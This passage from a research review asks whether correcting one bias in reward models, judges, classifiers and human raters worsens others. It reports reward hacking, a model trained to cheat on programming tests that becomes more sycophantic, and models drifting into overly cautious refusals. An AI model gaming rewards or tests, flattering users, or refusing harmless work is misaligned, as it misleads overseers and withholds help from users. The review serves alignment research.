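| Correct answers given up | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

The stronger penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but the models also became more confident and less accurate on trivia. MMLU accuracy and sycophancy showed no reliable change.

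The model was more overconfident with the stronger penalty, mostly because its accuracy fell. Average confidence was 24 percentage points above accuracy without a penalty and 43 points above with the stronger one. Accuracy fell by 15 points, while confidence rose by 4.

The weaker penalty achieved almost half of the reduction in length, and none of its side effects was clearly larger than chance would produce. The harm may begin only with stronger penalties, or four models may be too few to detect it.

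### What else could explain the lost accuracy?

Confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their starting levels in the runs with λ = 0, which used the same starting model, reward model and prompts. Reinforcement learning alone therefore didn't cause the damage. The penalty must be responsible, but these runs don't show how it caused the damage.

The researchers think this happened because the penalty discouraged hedging. They cite Zhang et al. (2025), who found that language models can write longer answers when unsure, and Leng et al. (2025), who found that reward models give the same answer a higher score when it comes with higher stated confidence. Under a length penalty, a model could shorten its answers by dropping qualifications and also gain reward for sounding confident.

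This is plausible, but the researchers did not check whether the reward model favoured confident answers in these runs. Confidence may have risen even without such a preference. With the stronger penalty, answers became shorter than the starting model's, so the penalty had more than cancelled any reward for length. In the linear formula, a negative covariance between length and confidence would then be enough to raise confidence above its starting level. The reward model stayed frozen throughout, so training changed the trained model's behaviour but not the reward model's weight for confidence.

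Hedging is also a poor explanation for the larger effect, because leaving out "I'm not sure" does not turn a right answer into a wrong one. Brevity itself might explain it, because a model that usually recalls a few related facts before answering could lose accuracy if training teaches it to skip them. Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that a constant length penalty lowers performance in models trained to reason at length. However, a trivia answer needs only a few words, and the researchers reported answer length for general prompts, not for trivia.

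The stable MMLU score can't settle this, because MMLU requires a single letter and a model that had learned to be brief would score just as well. A better test would limit the unpenalised models to equally short trivia answers and check whether their accuracy also fell. Counting refusals would also help, since they would be marked as wrong answers. The researchers think an increase in refusals is unlikely but did not measure it.

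The size of the loss is also uncertain. With 1,000 questions, one model's accuracy should vary by chance by only about 3 points either way, but the interval at λ = 8 is 29% to 52%. The four models must therefore have differed widely, and one or two bad runs could have caused much of the average fall.

These results come from one small model, one reward model and one set of prompts. The researchers cut off answers at 256 tokens during training, which left the unpenalised models little room to become more verbose. Longer training might have brought out other biases. Wang and colleagues (2026) audited the same reward model and found that it rewarded 10 of 17 features that another language model disfavoured, including triple spaces between words and invented supporting details. The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can damage something it did not target, but weaker evidence that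 the pressure moved specifically from length to confidence.

### Are shorter answers more sycophantic?

The sycophancy result may be null because sycophancy had little room to increase. The starting model, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, already gave up 65% of its correct answers when questioned. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that the largest rise in sycophancy generally comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers before any training on rewards. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned.

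The formula predicts a change only if sycophancy and length are related in the starting model's answers. To see whether they are related in practice, the researchers analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models. Each answer responded to a post on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every case, other users had decided that the poster was in the wrong. A language-model judge had labelled whether each answer endorsed what the poster did.

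Endorsing answers were on average 124.5 characters, or about 20 words, shorter (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0) after accounting for differences between models and posts. Each model also gave a separate one-word verdict on whether the person was at fault, but these verdicts had no reliable association with length. Answers from models that cleared the person were 15 characters shorter, with an interval from 30.3 shorter to 0.3 longer. The two measures of sycophancy agreed on only 72% of answers, and only the endorsement label describes the answer whose length the researchers measured.

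If a starting model had the same negative association between length and sycophancy, removing a reward for length would make its answers more sycophantic. But these data are observational. An answer that criticises someone may need more words to explain why, and the association across eight models may not hold among one model's answers to the same prompt. The data also measure endorsement of bad behaviour, whereas the length-penalty experiment measured whether a model gave up a correct answer.

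Other evidence points the opposite way. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, found that a model trained to exploit a reward model through either verbosity or sycophancy also showed more of the other. In such a case, correcting for length might reduce both. Whether the two rise together or move in opposite directions seems to depend on the model and the kind of sycophancy, so a developer would need to measure this in the model they plan to train.

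### Corrections that reduced other biases

Beigi and colleagues also tested a correction that doesn't target a single named cue. They trained one model, the hacker, to find answers that score well for the wrong reasons, and a second network, the auditor, to recognise such answers from the reward model's internal representations. In later training, they multiplied each reward by a factor based on the auditor's estimate of whether the answer was genuine, so suspicious answers received little reward.

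With Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary training raised sycophancy from 34.1% to 67.6%, while training with the auditor left it at 36.4%. Helpfulness was almost the same, at 78.6 compared with 79.2. A penalty for drift reduced sycophancy only to 53.8% and lowered helpfulness to 70.1. The formula would suggest this result, since a larger β shrinks all the changes from training, good and bad.

An auditor trained on one kind of exploitation also helped suppress others. But learning one kind of exploitation can lead a model to others. A model trained only to cheat on programming tests became 22.5% more sycophantic, though it was never rewarded for sycophancy.

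The same experiments included ODIN, a method originally designed to separate length from content in a reward model. It reduced sycophancy from 67.6% to 48.4%, but helpfulness fell to 67.2. If the researchers used ODIN unchanged, correcting for length also reduced sycophancy. If they adapted it to sycophancy, the drop shows only that the method reduced the bias it targeted.

Training can also correct a model directly, without a reward. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) trained a model to reason the same way whether or not the user had suggested an answer, then tested it on biases left out of the training. On average, biased reasoning fell from 43% to 27%, compared with 38% for a control model trained on its own ordinary answers. One of these biases barely changed, from 51% to 49%.

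These results are the clearest evidence against the idea that removing one bias makes others worse, though they concern a model's answers rather than its verdicts as a judge. They may also involve some overcorrection. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) found that this kind of training makes models follow cues less without teaching them which cues to follow. Africa and Mani (2026) reported that it can also entrench misaligned behaviour outside the training target.

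### Corrections for length in other training studies

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) reports that models trained with another length penalty still drifted into overly cautious answers. This is almost the opposite of overconfidence, but a length penalty could encourage it too, because refusals are short. The evidence is a set of selected examples, with no count of how often unpenalised models did the same, so the caution may have been there without the penalty.

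Srivastava and colleagues (2026) did count refusals. They retrained a reward model to ignore a range of irrelevant features, then used it to choose the best of several answers. It chose refusals of harmless requests slightly more often than the uncorrected reward model, by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points, however many answers it chose from. In a separate training test, the correction raised the length-controlled win rate from 52.4% to 59.9%.

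When researchers measured only overall quality, results depended heavily on the method:

- With the length-balanced data that Bu and colleagues tested, the model's answers averaged 125 tokens after reinforcement learning, down from 198 in the starting model, and it lost 45% of comparisons and won 25%. Their own method, which keeps credit for length on prompts that need it, won 37% and lost 28% against the uncorrected model, with somewhat shorter answers.
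- Shen and colleagues (2023) used a small extra model to absorb the length bias while the reward model trained, then discarded it. Human judges preferred the resulting model 57% of the time, counting ties as half, and its answers were shorter.
- Park and colleagues (2024) added a length penalty to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preferences without a separate reward model. In one summarisation setting, the win rate fell from about 56% to 45%, while most other settings showed no clear change.

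Park and colleagues' experiment also shows that a correction can fail on the model's own answers. In direct preference optimisation, the trained model's probabilities imply a reward for each answer. When the researchers measured this reward on answers the trained models had written, length explained 19% to 37% of its variation in 11 of 12 settings, even with the penalty.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* reports that models trained on its length-corrected rewards did not lose performance on tests of reasoning and knowledge. However, the correction was mild, lowering the correlation between reward and length only from 0.533 to 0.468. The length-penalty experiment also shows that a model can keep its performance on one knowledge test, in that case MMLU, while losing accuracy on another.

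A higher win rate also doesn't show that the trained model has avoided other biases, because a judge that favours confident answers could prefer a model that had become overconfident. *Reward Bias Substitution* surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with a measurement of how confident the trained model's answers were.

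## Does debiasing one attribute worsen others in other machine-learning models?

Few studies of judges measured a second bias before and after correcting the first. Such measurements are more common in research on image classifiers, stereotypes in language models and automated decisions about people, partly because datasets in those fields tend to label several attributes at once. The results apply to judges to the extent that the corrections and data resemble those used for judges.

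### Image classifiers with two shortcuts

An image classifier can learn to recognise an object by what usually surrounds it. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut, and it misleads a classifier much as length or formatting can mislead a judge. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) pointed out that most tests of methods for correcting shortcuts assumed there was only one, so they built UrbanCars, a dataset with two. Each image shows a car on a background with another object beside it, and the classifier must decide whether the car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In training, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object, such as a stop sign. Country cars are paired with country backgrounds and country objects, such as cows, at the same rates.

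An ordinary classifier was right on 97.6% of images with these proportions. It did much worse on unusual combinations, such as a truck in an alley. The researchers then tried four corrections that need labels for the shortcut, and gave them labels for the background only or for the object only. The table shows how far accuracy on unusual images was above or below accuracy on the usual mix, in percentage points:

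| Training method | Labels used | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Domain-independent | Background | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| Subsampling | Background | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Last-layer retraining | Background | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| Group DRO | Object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
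| Domain-independent | Object | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
| Subsampling | Object | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | Object | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |

In all eight cases, the loss from the labelled shortcut shrank while the loss from the other one grew. When the methods had labels for both shortcuts, all four reduced all three losses, but accuracy on the usual mix fell to between 71.1% and 91.6%.

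Corrections that need no labels often had the same problem. One of them, EIIL, uses an early version of the classifier to infer which images contain a shortcut. After one pass through the training data, the early version relied mainly on the background, so EIIL reduced the background loss to 4.2 points while the object loss rose to 24.7. After two passes, the early version relied about equally on the background and the object, and EIIL reduced the object loss to 6.8 points while the background loss rose to 21.5.

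Li and colleagues' proposed remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains several final layers on top of one shared network, each on images edited in a different way, for example with swapped backgrounds. Another classifier guesses which kind of image it has been given and gives more weight to the matching layer. On UrbanCars this reduced the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, and accuracy on the usual mix stayed at 96.7%. But the developer must list the shortcuts in advance, and the tests covered only listed shortcuts.

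The effects were smaller on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Many of its training images of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, so adding a watermark to test images made an ordinary classifier 30 points more accurate on cartons. Training against reliance on texture raised this gain to 36 points. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the extra 6 points amount to three images. Across all classes, the accuracy lost to the watermark hardly changed, rising from 25.4 to 25.9 points.

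### Did the other shortcut gain weight?

Li and colleagues describe the larger losses as increased reliance on the untreated shortcut, but such losses can arise without any change in that shortcut's weight. Suppose a classifier gives the car 3 points, the background 2 and the object 4, adding the points when a cue favors the right answer and subtracting them when it misleads. When only the object is misleading, the total is 3 + 2 − 4 = +1, and the classifier is right. If a correction removes the background's 2 points, the total becomes −1, and the classifier is wrong. The object's weight is still 4, but the background no longer offsets it.

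The UrbanCars results fit this account well. A classifier that ignores the background should do equally badly on images with an unusual object whether or not the background is also unusual. With background labels, the two losses were 27.0 and 25.2 points under domain-independent training, and 36.4 and 35.8 under subsampling. The loss when both shortcuts were unusual also fell in all eight cases. This doesn't rule out some increase in weight, which the experiment did not measure separately.

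Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, proves that training a simple linear classifier on images edited to make one shortcut random leaves the relative weights of the other shortcuts unchanged. Accuracy can fall in some groups of images, but never in the worst group.

Experiments with larger networks mostly agreed. In one, Alavi trained a classifier on photographs of birds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark:

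| Shortcuts corrected | Accuracy with a misleading watermark | Accuracy with a misleading background | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background | 93.5% | – | 93.4% |
| Watermark | – | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Both | – | – | 98.2% |

The side effect was much larger in images of cats and dogs with eight artificial shortcuts. Correcting for four of them lowered accuracy by an average of 42.4 points on images in which only the other four were misleading. *MiMu* (2025), which introduced a method for reducing several shortcuts at once, also left open the effect of interactions between them.

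Retraining a judge on edited answers is the closest equivalent. As with the linear judge's cancelling biases, removing only the length bias could make a judge less accurate on pairs where formatting alone favours the worse answer. It should still be more accurate on pairs where both length and formatting favour the worse answer.

UrbanCars labels record the car's true type, but the preference labels used to train judges may themselves contain a length bias. If they do, retraining a judge without length can increase the weight it gives to formatting through omitted-variable bias, a risk that UrbanCars excludes. The image results therefore support the idea that a remaining cue can decide more verdicts, but they are poor evidence for the stronger claim that the cue's weight grows.

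Faulty edits can make retraining much less effective. Alavi replaced the bird in some training images with a bird of the other class but kept the old label. When 5% of the images were mislabeled this way, correcting for the background alone gave 63.4% accuracy in the worst group instead of 93.4%. A developer who rewrites answers to retrain a judge could make a similar mistake if the rewrite changes which answer is better.

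### Four social attributes in language models

Research on social stereotypes comes closer to language-model judges because it uses the same kind of model. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and corrected each for one attribute at a time: gender, race, religion or profession. They used four techniques:

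- Logit steering removes a direction associated with the attribute from the model's internal representation at one layer.
- Activation patching does the same at the last five layers.
- BiasEdit changes some of the model's weights so that stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences become equally likely.
- Prompt debiasing adds an instruction to avoid stereotypes, with examples of neutral statements.

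After each correction, they measured all four attributes on StereoSet, a benchmark that gives a model a sentence and three possible continuations. After "My neighbor is Hispanic", for instance, one continuation is stereotyped, one contradicts the stereotype and one is about dogs. The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which the model finds the stereotyped continuation more likely than its opposite, so 50 means no preference. The coherence score is the percentage on which it finds at least one of the two relevant continuations more likely than the unrelated one. A combined score, ICAT, multiplies coherence by a measure of how close the stereotype score is to 50:

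ICAT = coherence × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

The 160 corrections significantly improved the target attribute's ICAT score in only 20.6% of cases. They significantly worsened the score for an untargeted attribute in 31.5% of 480 measurements. If all these changes were random, a 5% significance threshold would produce only about 12 such declines, so running many tests doesn't by itself explain the roughly 151 that occurred.

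A lower ICAT score does not necessarily mean more bias, though. If a model's stereotype score stays at 60 while its coherence score falls from 90 to 80, its ICAT score falls from 72 to 64. Chand and colleagues plot changes in the stereotype scores separately and describe many cases in which the target score fell while another rose, but they don't count how many untargeted scores rose or fell. The 31.5% is therefore the rate at which coherence, fairness or both got worse.

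The average changes were modest. Targeting race lowered the ICAT score by 1.70 points for race and 3.20 for profession, while targeting profession lowered the profession score by 3.16. Many runs had no successful correction whose side effects could be studied. The target stereotype score fell in about half of all runs: 72.5% with BiasEdit, 45% with prompting, 42.5% with activation patching and 35% with logit steering. These figures may overstate success because they count any fall, including one from 48 to 40, which takes the model further from neutrality.

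Religion showed both the largest beneficial and the largest harmful spillovers. Chand and colleagues suggest that models represent religion together with gender, ethnicity and profession, but they also note that the benchmark has few religion items (78, compared with 976 for race). With a stereotype score near 50, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/78), or 5.7 percentage points, and one changed item moves the score by 1.3 points. Comparing the same items before and after a correction can be more precise, but chance would still tend to produce the largest changes, in both directions, in the attribute with the fewest items.

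Some apparent benefits may also come from damage to the model. In one of the three most beneficial spillovers, coherence fell by more than 20%. A model that can no longer process the sentence properly may choose between continuations almost at random, which would bring its stereotype score close to 50. A damaged judge could pass a bias audit in the same way, since choosing at random also gives a signed bias score near zero.

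These techniques resemble several corrections for judges. Logit steering and activation patching use the same kind of projection that *One Bias After Another* applied to reward models. Prompt debiasing resembles a warning in a judge's instructions. None of the techniques resembles order-swapping, which leaves the model unchanged and combines its verdicts on two versions of the same input. The spillovers in StereoSet are therefore no reason to expect order-swapping to make a judge more sensitive to length.

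*When Debiasing Backfires* (2026) examined corrections that change the data in advance and found side effects that standard benchmarks often missed.

### Training against gender bias alone

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, used direct preference optimisation to train three models on gender questions, then tested them on other attributes. The models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, released in 2023 and 2024. The questions came from BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark of social bias.

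Each BBQ question appears in two contexts. In one example, parents choose between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the model must say who is a good preschool teacher. The ambiguous version doesn't give enough information to tell, so the right answer is "Not answerable". In the clear version, the man has more experience and the woman has bad reviews, so the right answer is the man.

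Averaged over both contexts, accuracy rose for every attribute in every model, by a mean of 14.5 points in Mistral, 7.6 in Llama and 3.7 in Qwen. Gender-only training therefore had mostly beneficial side effects on this measure. Ambiguous questions gave a more mixed picture:

| Attribute | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, on questions held out of training | 88.6% → 99.4% | 69.6% → 89.4% | 99.4% → 100% |
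| Race or ethnicity | 88.7% → 95.3% | 68.5% → 80.1% | 94.8% → 96.3% |
| Age | 74.6% → 76.6% | 42.1% → 48.4% | 69.4% → 77.8% |
| Disability | 76.9% → 79.1% | 50.8% → 46.8% | 91.1% → 95.4% |
| Physical appearance | 88.8% → 77.8% | 57.6% → 43.3% | 88.1% → 85.7% |

Accuracy on ambiguous questions about physical appearance fell in all three models, by 11.0, 14.3 and 2.4 points. Llama's accuracy on sexual orientation also fell, by 5.6 points. Counting transgender identity separately from gender, accuracy fell in 8 of the 27 combinations of model and untargeted attribute and rose in the other 19. Some published statistics contain errors, including an impossible p-value of 1.611, but the figures for physical appearance agree with the separately reported averages.

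Accuracy may have fallen here because the models became more willing to name someone, not because they stereotyped more. On an ambiguous question, naming either person is wrong, whether or not the choice fits the stereotype. On clear questions about physical appearance, where the right answer names someone, accuracy rose from 47.3% to 72.5% in Mistral, from 68.0% to 88.2% in Llama and from 66.9% to 75.6% in Qwen. Counting how often the models chose the stereotyped person would show whether bias had grown as well.

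The difference between contexts matters for judges too. Correcting for length might reduce formatting bias on average but increase it when two answers are almost equally good. An audit that pools these close pairs with easy ones would miss the increase.

### Fairness in automated decisions

Many fairness studies use simpler models that predict, for example, whether someone will default on a loan or reoffend. These studies usually compare a privileged group with an unprivileged one on measures such as the share of people who receive the favourable prediction. In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) applied 11 corrections to five datasets, each with two protected attributes, such as sex and race. They corrected for one attribute and measured fairness for the other.

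Fairness for the untargeted attribute fell in 57.5% of scenarios on average. That is close to the 50% that random changes would produce, so the size of the changes is more informative. The fall was statistically significant and large in 29.1% of scenarios on average, but the corrections varied widely. Three caused large falls in 63% to 69% of scenarios, while five did so in fewer than 5%.

Reject option classification, one of the three most harmful methods, shows how correcting bias on one attribute can worsen it on another. It changes only uncertain predictions, giving the favourable outcome to unprivileged people and the unfavourable one to privileged people. Suppose a developer uses it to correct for sex in a model that favours men and white people. Many uncertain cases will be white women and non-white men, because each has one characteristic the model favours and one it doesn't. The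 correction gives the favourable outcome to the white women and denies it to the non-white men, so the gap between white and non-white people grows.

An evaluator could cause the same problem without changing the judge, by awarding every close call to the shorter answer. If a judge favours both length and formatting, close calls between equally good answers will often be between a long, plain answer and a short, formatted one. The formatted answer would then win, which reduces length bias but increases the effect of formatting on the results.

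The correlation between attributes may also matter. Chen and colleagues found that debiasing one attribute worsened fairness on the other less often when the privileged groups overlapped more (rank correlation −0.64 across ten tasks). That agrees with the linear judge, in which subtracting one bias helps with another when the two cues are positively correlated. But the attributes in these datasets were almost independent (correlations between −0.07 and +0.10), so the pattern may not hold for cues as closely linked as length and formatting.

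A later comparison, *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025), also found that side effects depend heavily on the method. Two corrections that add synthetic training examples roughly doubled the gap in favourable predictions on the untargeted attribute. The other five changed that gap by at most 1.5%, while reducing the gap on the targeted attribute by 24% to 57%. Large side effects are avoidable, at least in these simpler models.

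### Fair on each attribute, unfair on combinations

A model that looks fair on each attribute after a correction may still be unfair to some combinations of attributes. Suppose 50 white men, 50 white women, 50 non-white men and 50 non-white women apply to a bank for loans. The bank approves all the white men and non-white women and rejects everyone else. Its approval rate is 50% for men, women, white people and non-white people, but 0% for white women and non-white men.

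Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu named this problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018). As Chand and colleagues summarise it, the paper showed that a model can meet a fairness standard for separate groups and still be unfair where those groups overlap. Researchers therefore also measure intersectional fairness, usually as the largest difference between any two subgroups. In the loan example, that difference is 100 percentage points, although the differences by sex and by race are both zero.

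Chen and colleagues tested whether correcting for two attributes at once could improve intersectional fairness. The best method did so in 98.3% of scenarios, and reject option classification in only 6.7%. Targeting both attributes reduced accuracy only slightly more than targeting one, with average relative losses of 2.4% and 2.1%. The loss in F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, roughly doubled from 0.8% to 1.7%.

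A judge can have the same hidden problem if it prefers long answers when both have markdown but short answers when both are plain. If an audit set's length pairs are split evenly between markdown and plain text, the two preferences can cancel, making the signed bias score for length zero. The formatting score can be zero for the same reason if the judge prefers markdown in long answers and plain text in short ones. To detect this, an evaluator has to report length bias separately for plain and formatted pairs, and formatting bias separately for short and long ones.

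## What happened when human raters were trained to avoid particular errors?

Long before anyone used a language model as a judge, psychologists tried to train managers to avoid typical errors in rating their employees. They generally assumed that ratings with fewer errors would be more accurate. From the mid-1970s, a few experiments measured errors and accuracy separately, and the two often did not improve together.

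### Halo, leniency and range restriction

Three errors received most of the attention. Halo is failing to distinguish between aspects of someone's work. For example, a manager impressed by an employee's planning might also give high marks for teamwork. Leniency is rating people higher than their work deserves. Range restriction is giving good and bad workers nearly the same rating.

Researchers usually compute all three from the ratings alone. Suppose a rater scores three workers from 1 to 7:

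| Worker | Planning | Rapport | Handling conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 6 |

- For halo, a common measure is the standard deviation of each worker's ratings across the dimensions. Here it is 0.58, 0 and 0.58, an average of 0.38. A small spread counts as strong halo. Another measure is the correlation between dimensions, where a high correlation counts as halo.
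- For leniency, the usual measure is the average rating minus the midpoint of the scale, here 5.44 − 4 = 1.44.
- For range restriction, it is the standard deviation of different workers' ratings on one dimension, here 0.58 on each.

By these measures the rater seems to make all three errors, but the ratings could also be correct. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, point out that ratings of a worker who is equally good at everything have the same small spread that halo produces. Comparing the average rating with the midpoint is also unreliable, because employers select and train people so that the typical worker will be better than the midpoint.

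### Measuring accuracy with scripted videotapes

To measure accuracy, researchers need to know what the ratings should have been. In *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, Borman (1977) developed videotapes of people performing two jobs and had 14 experts rate the performances. The experts agreed closely (median intraclass correlation 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement), so Borman used their average ratings as reference scores, known as true scores.

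*A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983) describes how the tapes for one of the jobs were made. Five experts first estimated how strongly the dimensions of a manager's work correlate in practice. Borman used these estimates to generate realistic sets of target scores for eight managers, then wrote scripts to match the scores. In each five- to nine-minute tape, an actor played a manager talking to a problem employee. The 14 experts studied the scripts before giving their ratings. The resulting scores are the closest this research has to correct answers, although they are still expert opinion.

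One measure of accuracy is the average distance between a rater's scores and the reference scores. Another, which Borman used, is the correlation between the two across workers on one dimension. They can disagree. If the reference scores for three workers are 2, 3 and 4, a rater who gives 4, 5 and 6 has a perfect correlation but is two points too high every time. Stamoulis (1990), in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training*, therefore preferred a scheme that the psychologist Lee Cronbach had proposed in 1955. It divides a rater's error into four components:

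- Elevation is about the overall average. A rater who gives every score exactly one point too high is wrong only on this component.
- Differential elevation is about differences between workers. It shows whether the rater knows who is better overall, and by how much.
- Stereotype accuracy is about differences between dimensions. It shows whether the rater knows, for example, that these managers as a group are better at planning than at motivating people.
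- Differential accuracy is about each worker's own pattern of strengths and weaknesses, such as one manager who motivates people well but plans badly when most others do the opposite.

When errors are squared, the four components add up to the total. The components show why some rating errors matter more for certain decisions. Constant leniency affects only elevation, so it doesn't change who gets promoted, and an analyst can correct it with a statistical adjustment such as a many-facet Rasch model. A rater with extreme halo, who gives each worker the same overall score on every dimension, can still be perfect on elevation and differential elevation. Those ratings would be enough to decide whom to promote, but not what training each person needs.

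### What error training did to accuracy

Latham, Wexley and Pursell (1975) developed the most influential form of error training, a workshop described in *Training Managers to Minimize Rating Errors in the Observation of Behavior*. They randomly assigned 60 managers to the workshop, a group discussion or a control group. In the workshop, managers rated people on videotape, compared their ratings and discussed how to avoid halo and three other errors. Six months later, the workshop group made fewer errors than the discussion group. But like other early studies, this one did not compare the ratings with valid reference scores, so it couldn't show whether the ratings had become more accurate.

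Borman (1975), in *Effects of Instructions to Avoid Halo Error on Reliability and Validity*, used much simpler training. A short lecture warned 90 low- and middle-level managers not to give someone similar ratings on every dimension because of a general impression. Halo fell significantly, but Stamoulis reports no clear trend in validity, which Borman measured as the correlation with the group's average ratings from before the lecture. This test was weak because if the managers had shared a halo error before the lecture, the standard would have contained it too, and a manager who overcame it would have seemed less accurate. Saal and colleagues, however, take the same data to suggest that the managers agreed less with one another but may have described individual workers more accurately.

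Borman's next experiment used the videotapes and expert scores. In *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979), each of 123 college students used one of five rating formats, with or without training based on the workshop. Training reduced halo significantly, though by different amounts for the two jobs, but it did not improve accuracy.

Accuracy fell in two other studies that Stamoulis reviews. Bernardin and Pence (1980) compared students who had received error training with an untrained group. The trained students' ratings were further, on average, from scores supplied by a separate group of raters. Hedge and Kavanagh (1988) trained university supervisors and found that accuracy fell on Borman's correlation measure. Since one study measured distance and the other correlation, the harm doesn't depend on a single way of scoring accuracy.

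### An experiment with both kinds of training

Pulakos tested whether training could improve accuracy directly. She randomly assigned 108 students to four groups of 27, which received error training, accuracy training, both or neither. Accuracy training taught the students what good, average and poor performance looked like on each dimension. Each program lasted 90 minutes and used the same two practice tapes. The students then rated six other managers on five dimensions, using a seven-point scale.

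| Measure | No training | Error training | Accuracy training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from reference scores | 1.33 | 1.22 | 0.92 | 1.06 |
| Correlation with reference scores | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Spread across dimensions (higher means less halo) | 0.95 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 1.18 |
| Excess correlation between dimensions | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Average rating minus average reference score | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.01 | −0.03 |

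Pulakos analysed the correlations between the students' ratings and the reference scores on a transformed scale, and the table converts the averages back to ordinary correlations. The excess correlation measures how much more closely the dimensions were related in the students' ratings than in the reference scores, and it is still on the transformed scale.

Error training reduced halo. Untrained students saw much stronger links between the dimensions than the experts did, and error training removed almost all of the excess, so on average it did not overcorrect. Pulakos concludes that it had no effect on accuracy, but that is true only of the distance between the ratings and the reference scores, which shrank too little to rule out chance. The correlation between the two rose significantly, from 0.68 to 0.77. These results favor error training more than those of the earlier studies did.

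But error training made accuracy training less effective. Adding it significantly lowered the correlation, from 0.84 to 0.77, while the increase in distance from 0.92 to 1.06 was not significant. The combined group had to learn twice as much in the same 90 minutes, so it may have absorbed less of the accuracy training. Or the students may have paid attention to their own ratings instead of the managers. Several said they had deliberately spread out their ratings to avoid errors when they would have preferred to rate a manager more evenly.

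### Did trainees replace one habit with another?

Bernardin and Pence thought that error training taught raters a new response habit. Trainees learn to replace high, similar ratings with lower, more varied ones, whether or not the new ratings fit the person they are rating.

The script for Pulakos's error training shows how this could happen. The trainer introduced the manager on the first tape as very good, but the manager's reference scores ranged from 3.31 for structuring the interview to 6.08 for developing the employee. The trainer then told students who had given high ratings throughout that they had committed a halo error, and warned them that people are seldom all good or all bad. Under the script, the trainer could not reveal the reference scores, so the students learned that uniform ratings were suspicious but not which of their ratings were too high.

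This advice was correct for the manager on the first tape, but not all eight managers were so uneven. One was poor on all five dimensions, with reference scores between 1.50 and 2.79. A student who looked for that manager's strengths would have become less accurate.

The results are consistent with trainees learning a new habit but don't establish that they did. Trainees who became less careful or more confused would rate more randomly, which would also weaken the correlations between dimensions and reduce accuracy. Bernardin and Buckley suggested in 1981 that trainees may also give the ratings they think the experimenter wants, which would change their answers during the study without creating a lasting habit. Pulakos's experiment contradicted part of the account, because error training did not reduce leniency.

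The students' comments are the most direct evidence for the habit, but they are anecdotes from people who had received both kinds of training. A better test would compare rating accuracy for workers whose reference scores are nearly equal and workers whose scores vary. If trainees spread out everyone's ratings, accuracy should fall most for the first group, whereas random errors should reduce it for both.

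Even if the account is right, it describes overcorrection rather than bias substitution, because the raters would have gone from too little variation to too much without giving more weight to another irrelevant cue. Borman raised the possibility of substitution in 1979, noting that most training studies measured only a few errors and could have missed others that became worse. Pulakos's experiment gives little sign of substitution, since leniency was only slightly, and not significantly, higher with error training than without it.

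### Why less halo can mean less accuracy

A small example shows why a standard measure of halo can't tell whether training has helped. Suppose one worker deserves a 5 on all three dimensions, and another deserves a 3, a 4 and a 5. An untrained rater gives each worker the same score on every dimension. A trained rater has learned to vary the scores but has not learned to observe the work any better:

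| Deserved scores | Rater | Scores given | Spread | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | Untrained | 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 5, 5 | Trained | 6, 5, 4 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3, 4, 5 | Untrained | 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 3, 4, 5 | Trained, guesses the right order | 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 4, 5 | Trained, guesses the wrong order | 5, 4, 3 | 1 | 1.33 |

The trained rater's scores always have a spread of 1, so the halo measure improves by the same amount every time. Accuracy gets worse for the even worker. For the uneven worker, it improves only if the rater knows which dimension deserves the higher score. If the rater guesses and is right half the time, the average distance is 0.67, which is no better than giving every dimension the same score.

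Some halo can be sensible. Suppose a rater has seen a manager plan well and build good rapport, but has rarely seen them handle conflict. If these skills tend to go together, an above-average rating for handling conflict is a better guess than the midpoint. Training the rater to ignore the general impression would remove useful information, as some corrections for length bias do.

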